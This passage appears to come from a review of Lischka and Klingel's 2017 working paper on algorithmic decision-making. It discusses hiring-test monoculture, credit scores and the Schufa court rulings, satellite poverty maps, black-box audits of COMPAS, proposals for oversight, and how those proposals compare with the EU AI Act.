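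Lischka and Klingel draw a different lesson from Behm's case, that society should ensure a diversity of systems. Suppose seven employers each use a test that wrongly rejects a suitable person half the time. If the tests err independently, the chance that all seven reject that person is 1 in 128. If all seven employers use the same test and get the same result, the chance is 1 in 2. In both situations a suitable applicant passes 3.5 tests on average, but with a shared test, half of suitable applicants pass everywhere and the other half nowhere.

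The benefit of diversity depends on the tests making independent errors. If seven companies sell different tests that all ask about mood swings, an applicant with bipolar disorder may fail every one. Diversity also does little to make the tests falsifiable, although Lischka and Klingel suggest it would help. If Behm had become a manager elsewhere, the seven employers still would not have learned that they had misjudged him.

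Researchers have since studied the problem under the name "algorithmic monoculture". Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically in 2021 that employers can make worse hires overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found in experiments in 2022 that systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same people. But *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, pointed out that a shared system also has an advantage, because it gives less of an edge to people who have time to send out many applications. When the tests are independent, each extra application gives them another chance of being accepted.

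In Germany, Knobloch and Hustedt (2019) warned of a related effect, that companies' workforces could gradually become more uniform. The Bertelsmann Stiftung published their follow-up, *Der maschinelle Weg zum passenden Personal*, with another think tank. Knobloch and Hustedt cited a 2018 survey in which only 35 percent of the population knew that employers used algorithms to choose staff.

Lischka and Klingel considered lawsuits a weak remedy, because rejected applicants rarely know what went wrong and have little money. American courts have since become more open to such claims. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its platform. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed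 other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Workday denies discriminating, and neither decision settled whether it did. In January 2026, job seekers sued another provider, Eightfold, arguing that its scores for applicants fall under the US law on credit reports.

### Credit scores outside lending

Credit scores estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, but the data behind them are often wrong. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people check their credit reports. Of these, 26 percent found errors, 21 percent obtained a correction and 13 percent had their score changed as a result.

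Missing data can be as harmful as wrong data. Some 70 million Americans had no credit score, or a poor one based on very little information. The Policy and Economic Research Council tested what happened when lenders also counted electricity and telephone payments. Of the people with little credit history, 25 percent moved into a better risk category and 6 percent into a worse one. This is one of the few results in the working paper that suggest how more data might widen participation. The test measured only changes in risk category, not whether people then received loans or repaid them.

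Lischka and Klingel are mainly concerned about the use of credit data for purposes other than lending. Car insurers in most US states charged people with poor credit scores more, in some cases up to $1,301 a year more, regardless of how they drove. In a 2012 survey, 47 percent of personnel departments said they checked the credit of at least some job applicants. The hiring example fits the chapter less well than the insurance one, because American credit bureaus generally give employers a report of debts and payments, not a score. An employer who rejects someone over an old debt may therefore not be using an algorithm.

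Lischka and Klingel call it "more than doubtful" that credit scores reveal anything about the risk of accidents. This was too sceptical for insurance, because a 2007 Federal Trade Commission study had found that scores based on credit history did predict how many claims drivers made and how much those claims cost. The stronger part of their argument still holds, because even an accurate score can carry a disadvantage from one part of life into another. For instance, someone who loses a job and falls behind on payments may then pay more for car insurance and have a harder time finding work.

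Lischka and Klingel argue that data protection law alone cannot deal with the harm. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, US credit bureaus may sell data about a person only for certain purposes, and the data must be accurate. But the bureaus also sell "marketing scores" for a household or a block of houses. Companies treat these scores as outside the law because they do not describe an identified individual, yet can still use them to decide which offers residents see. Correcting an individual's file doesn't prevent this. Accurate data also doesn't settle whether a bad credit history should count against a job applicant.

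However, the marketing scores show a gap in one American statute rather than a limit of all data protection law. European courts have since gone further with data protection law than readers of the chapter would have expected.

### Schufa before the courts

In 2014, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in Schufa's favour in the case of a woman who had failed to get a loan and wanted to know how Schufa had calculated her score. The court let her learn which data Schufa held about her, but treated the formula's weights and the groups Schufa compared her with as trade secrets.

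In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice decided a different case under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. Schufa argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. If the court had agreed, neither would have had to explain the result, because the bank didn't know how the score was calculated and Schufa had supposedly decided nothing. The court held instead that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards permits them, or if the person has explicitly consented.

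The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of which of her data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. Giving her only a formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. EU law therefore no longer allows the blanket secrecy that German judges accepted in 2014.

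German legislation has been slower to change. The EU court seriously doubted that Germany's existing scoring provision was compatible with EU law. In 2024 the government proposed a replacement that would have banned the use of addresses and social media data in scores, but parliament had not passed it by the early election of February 2025. From 20 November 2026, a new EU directive on consumer credit gives borrowers the right to have a person review an automated credit check and bars lenders from using social network data. Schufa announced a simpler score for 2026, based on twelve published criteria and ranging from 100 to 999 points, so that people can calculate it themselves. The explanations help people challenge a score, but they do not settle Lischka and Klingel's larger question of whether landlords or telephone companies should use one.

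### Poverty maps

In the poverty case, the software is supposed to measure location. Household surveys are expensive and rare in much of rural Africa, so in a 2016 *Science* paper Neal Jean and colleagues at Stanford University tried to estimate poverty from satellite images. They first trained a neural network to predict from daytime images how brightly an area is lit at night, which taught it to recognise features such as roads, towns and farmland. They then used survey results to determine how these features relate to household spending and wealth in a village.

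Lischka and Klingel write that the method maps poverty "almost as well as" much more expensive surveys. They report a correlation coefficient of 0.75 for satellite images in Rwanda, compared with 0.62 for an earlier method based on mobile phone data. In the *Science* article, these figures are squared correlations, which means that the estimates explain 75 and 62 percent of the variation in wealth between places.

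Both figures measure how closely satellite images could reproduce survey results, which the researchers treated as the truth, so they don't compare the two as rival methods. The 0.75 was the best result among five countries and concerned possessions. For household spending, the measure that Lischka and Klingel praise as long established in development aid, the models explained only 37 to 55 percent of the variation. The images are useful where no recent survey exists, but the article doesn't support the claim that they are nearly as good as one.

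During the pandemic in 2020, an aid programme in Togo used the technique in this way. The government and the charity GiveDirectly used satellite-based maps to find the country's 100 poorest cantons, then used mobile phone records to choose who there would receive cash. Emily Aiken and colleagues evaluated the phone-based selection in *Nature* in 2022. They found that it missed 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than selection by location alone would have, but 9 to 35 percent more than selection from a complete register of households, which Togo did not have.

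## What oversight did it call for, and how was it received in Germany?

"Wenn Maschinen Menschen bewerten" ends by demanding independent checks. Lischka and Klingel write that they could analyse their cases only because outsiders had examined the systems. In their examples, ProPublica analysed the reoffending scores, the US Government Accountability Office audited the FBI's face search, and the French pupils' association Droits des lycéens fought for the admissions code. All three spent time and money on the work. Lischka and Klingel object that public debate about a system depends on whether such an organisation takes it up, and say this must change.

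"Wenn Maschinen Menschen bewerten" asks for quality criteria that cover every stage, from defining a system's goals to using it, and offers the nine needs for action as a starting point. Lischka and Klingel don't say how this would be done, and they name no regulator, law, audit standard or source of funding.

### Who did the checking

The claim that only outsiders made the analysis possible holds for the three systems that Lischka and Klingel name, where outsiders uncovered problems that the operators had not reported. But it is too broad, because the chapters on lead poisoning and poverty maps draw mainly on what the developers had published, and nobody had independently tested the hiring software.

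The three organisations also differed in their resources and legal powers. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress and has a legal right to see agencies' records. It already provides the kind of permanent, publicly funded scrutiny that Lischka and Klingel seem to want. ProPublica is funded by donations, and both it and the pupils' association had to use laws on access to public records.

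Those laws apply to public authorities, so they are little help with private employers and credit bureaus. According to Lischka and Klingel, Kronos, a provider of hiring tests, resisted requests for information even from US federal agencies. A watchdog would therefore need a legal right to the data as well as more money.

### Checking without full publication

Lischka and Klingel concede that disclosing a system's criteria lets people adapt to them, as French pupils did when they ranked courses strategically. They therefore suggest that independent experts could check a system without its operator publishing every detail. They give less weight to the French ministry's argument that publishing the code would help hackers, because the ministry could fix any weakness this exposed.

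The French case is a poor argument for secrecy, though, because secrecy there only protected the advantage of families who already knew how to rank courses. Krafft and Zweig (2018) give a better example in *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann*. After Google's founders published their method for ranking web pages in 1998, website owners built networks of pages that linked to one another and bought links from trusted sites to move up in the results.

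Krafft and Zweig also show how much an outsider can learn without the code. In a black-box analysis, the examiner compares a system's input data with its results and, where possible, with what happened later. They tried this on COMPAS, the reoffending score, with ProPublica's data. The company behind COMPAS put the score's quality at 70 percent, and Krafft and Zweig got the same figure. This means that in a random pair of one person who reoffended and one who didn't, the reoffender has the higher score 70 percent of the time.

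A judge, however, has to assess one defendant at a time. Krafft and Zweig give an example with 100 people, of whom 10 reoffend. Ranked from the highest score to the lowest, the reoffenders are in places 4, 5, 19, 20, 21, 35, 36, 59, 60 and 66. There are 900 ways to pair a reoffender with someone who does not reoffend, and the reoffender ranks higher in 630 of them, or 70 percent. Yet only two of the top ten people reoffend. The real data on serious crimes such as assault and robbery were similar. The ranking was correct for 70 percent of pairs, but only 20 percent of the people in the high-risk group went on to commit such a crime.

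So the working paper's compromise is feasible, at least where someone records what people did after a system assessed them. It would work less well for hiring, where no such record exists for rejected applicants. Krafft and Zweig themselves consider black-box analysis insufficient for systems the state uses. They want quality control during development, so that the public is not the first to discover that a system is inadequate.

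### How much scrutiny, and when

Lischka and Klingel want the demands on a system to depend on its effects on society and on people's basic rights. A spell-checker or a navigation system needs less scrutiny than software that labels someone a credit risk or a likely criminal. They don't define levels or thresholds, and their own cases show why doing so is difficult. A seemingly minor system, such as a personality test for a part-time supermarket job, becomes more serious when most local employers use similar tests. A regulator would therefore have to know how widely a system is used, as well as what it does.

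Lischka and Klingel want public debate before a system goes into use. Society should decide which definition of fairness applies to scores that predict reoffending, and how many false suspicions it will accept from facial recognition searches. Otherwise, they argue, a few designers make these choices, which people then come to see as unalterable.

How useful such a debate is depends on what people know at that point. They can choose between two definitions of fairness in advance, but they can't know a particular system's error rates until someone has tested it. Tests on old records can give a first estimate, as in the lead project, and a limited trial can give a better one. Lischka and Klingel partly allow for this by also calling for continued evaluation after introduction. But they don't say who should organise the debate or whether its outcome should be binding. They also ask how oversight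 could keep pace with constantly changing software, and leave the question open.

Finally, Lischka and Klingel argue that society should ask whether to use a system at all. This question goes beyond accuracy, because one of their principles is that software must not undo the sharing of risks. Suppose a health insurance fund has 1,000 members, and software correctly predicts that 100 of them will cost €12,000 each next year and the other 900 will cost €2,000 each. If all members share the costs equally, everyone pays €3,000. If the fund charges each member the predicted cost, the sick pay €12,000 each. Better software would not restore the sharing of risks, because the predictions are already correct.

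The fund could also use the same prediction to offer those 100 people better care without anyone paying more. The principle therefore rules out certain uses of a prediction, not the software. It also covers only risks society has already decided to share, so it can't settle whether car insurers should use credit scores, the question Lischka and Klingel raise in their chapter on credit.

### The table of opportunities and risks

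A table in the conclusion summarises the case studies under nine headings. Each row pairs an opportunity with a related risk, as in these three examples.

| Heading | Opportunity | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Software applies the same rules to everyone and has no bad days | It repeats a faulty rule in every case and cannot respond to unusual circumstances |
| Verifiability | Designers can make a system easy to understand and test | The design or the way a system is run often limits independent tests |
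| Personalization | Many people get tailored services that only a few could afford before | Only a privileged few still have a person decide their case |

Lischka and Klingel's point about consistency relies on a study of 1,112 parole rulings in Israel, which found that judges decided in prisoners' favour more often early in the day and after food breaks. The study is weaker evidence than it seems. In 2011 Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the cases were not heard in random order, because prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last before a break.

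The rows also describe different kinds of problem. The opportunity and the risk of consistency both come from applying one rule to everyone, which does good if the rule is sound and harm if it isn't. The remedy is to test the rule and let a person handle exceptions. With verifiability, the operator can get the benefit without the risk by designing the system for outside checks, so a law could require this. The table doesn't make this distinction or weigh the opportunities against the risks.

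### What the 2018 follow-up added

In 2018, Lischka and Julia Krüger, an independent social scientist, collected possible solutions from the international debate in *Damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen*, a second working paper for the Bertelsmann Stiftung. For each proposal, they say who would have to act and by what means, which the 2017 paper had not done.

Several proposals deal directly with the gaps in the earlier argument:

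- **Legal access:** Lawmakers should remove legal obstacles to outside checks. Researchers often test websites with invented user accounts or collect data automatically, which can violate terms of service, copyright law or computer crime law. Krüger and Lischka warned that a German bill on "digital trespass", then before the Bundestag, could make such research a crime.
- **Lawsuits by associations:** Consumer and anti-discrimination groups should be able to sue on behalf of many people, because individuals rarely have the information or the incentive to do so. This would help applicants like Kyle Behm.
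- **Explanations:** Operators could tell people what would have changed the result, for instance how much more a rejected borrower would have had to earn. The EU Court of Justice later accepted that an explanation of this kind might be enough.
- **A public agency:** A central agency for algorithmic systems would classify them by risk, identify those that need an audit, a certificate or a ban, and develop standards. Existing authorities would build up expertise in their own fields.

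Krüger and Lischka also make a better case for funding watchdogs than the 2017 paper did. They argue that publishing code achieves little unless someone has the time and skill to read it. Their example is Heartbleed, a serious security flaw in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts internet traffic. Anyone could read the code, but the flaw went unnoticed for years, and it emerged in 2014 that essentially one full-time employee maintained the program.

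Technical skill is not always necessary, however. In Australia, the benefits agency Centrelink used software that automatically sent people demands to repay money, and an early analysis found at least 20,000 errors. Public debate began when organisations representing those affected collected individual cases and took them to the media. Krüger and Lischka disclose that the Bertelsmann Stiftung funded one watchdog, AlgorithmWatch, so the foundation had a stake in this proposal.

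The follow-up is still closer to a list of options than a plan. Krüger and Lischka classify legal access, lawsuits by associations, public supervision and the agency as only "ideas". Before designing any supervision, they want a survey of where such systems are in use in Germany, which authorities already oversee those fields and where the gaps are. They admit that many proposals lack detail and a clear division of tasks, and they prefer to examine existing solutions rather than regulate hastily.

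### Who cited the working paper

In June 2018 a Fraunhofer research centre on public IT published *(Un)berechenbar?* (Mohabbat Kar, Thapa and Parycek 2018), a volume of essays on algorithms in government and society that grew out of a conference in late 2017. Two of its chapters cite "Wenn Maschinen Menschen bewerten". One, *Was zu tun ist, damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen* by Krüger and Lischka, cites it for the advantages of algorithmic decision-making, so Lischka is citing his own work. The other, by Krafft and Zweig, cites it in a footnote to support the statement that algorithms already rate bank customers' creditworthiness.

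Katharina Zweig had written a paper on sources of error in ADM for the same Bertelsmann project and had published with Lischka, and the 2017 paper cites her work. These citations of the 2017 paper therefore show that people close to the project used it as a reference, but not that its ideas about oversight had persuaded anyone.

The volume gave Lischka access to a political audience. Mohabbat Kar and colleagues also included position papers by the Federation of German Consumer Organisations and by members of the Bundestag from four parties: Saskia Esken (SPD), Renate Künast (Greens), Nadine Schön (CDU) and Jimmy Schulz (FDP). Their introduction describes a campaign then under way to work out Schufa's secret credit formula. Public debate still relied on such efforts a year after Lischka and Klingel had complained that it did.

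The Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) prepares background papers for members of parliament. In August 2017, its paper *Algorithmen* cited *Digitale Öffentlichkeit*, the foundation's sister paper by Lischka and Christian Stöcker on public debate online, as a source on the growing importance of social networks.

In October the service summarized the subject in a two-page note, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2017). It reports calls for disclosure, democratic control, and access to data for researchers and regulators, all close to what Lischka and Klingel wanted. The note does not list the working paper among its five sources, but it does list Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Lischka and Klingel had also relied heavily on that book, which could explain some of the overlap. The note wrongly describes COMPAS as software that predicts reoffending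 by burglars, an error that the working paper's chapter on COMPAS would have corrected.

### Similar demands from politicians and experts

Several German politicians and experts made similar demands, but this does not show that they took them from the paper. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, justice minister Heiko Maas called for transparency and supervision of algorithms in 2017, and economics minister Brigitte Zypries wanted a digital agency to oversee online platforms. The economics ministry had already proposed a federal digital agency in 2016, the year before the paper. Krüger and Lischka refer to that plan when they describe the aims of their own agency, so in this case they drew on the ministry's idea.

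In 2019 the Data Ethics Commission, an expert panel appointed by the federal government, recommended five levels of regulation according to a system's potential for harm, from no special rules to a ban. It also proposed a national centre of expertise to support existing authorities. These recommendations are much more specific than the working paper's call for scrutiny in proportion to the stakes. They are closer to the 2018 follow-up, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that the commission drew on it.

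### Comparison with the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, meets some of the working paper's demands. Its rules are stricter for riskier uses. The "high-risk" uses include selecting job applicants, deciding on university admission, rating people's creditworthiness and helping police assess the risk that someone will offend. The Act thus draws the line between minor and serious uses that Lischka and Klingel had left open.

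It also bans some uses outright, but only a short list of practices, such as certain forms of social scoring. It differs from Lischka and Klingel on shared risks, classing software that sets individual prices for health insurance as high-risk rather than banning it. In Germany, members of the public health insurance funds are protected mainly by social law, which ties contributions to income rather than health.

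The Act requires public bodies and some companies, including lenders that score borrowers, to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they use it, and to report the result to the supervisory authority. It does not require a public debate.

The Act only partly provides for independent checking, the working paper's main concern. For most high-risk uses, providers check whether their own systems meet the requirements. Supervisory authorities can demand documents and data and, under certain conditions, the source code. Journalists and campaign groups have no comparable right, although they are meant to be able to look up many of the systems in use in a public register. Consumer associations can bring collective lawsuits over violations, as Krüger and Lischka had proposed.

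The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for most duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

The German cabinet approved a bill to implement the Act in February 2026. It gives the main supervisory role to the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy, and leaves much of the financial sector to the existing regulator, BaFin. This resembles the arrangement Krüger and Lischka outlined in 2018, which combined central expertise with authorities that specialize in their own fields.
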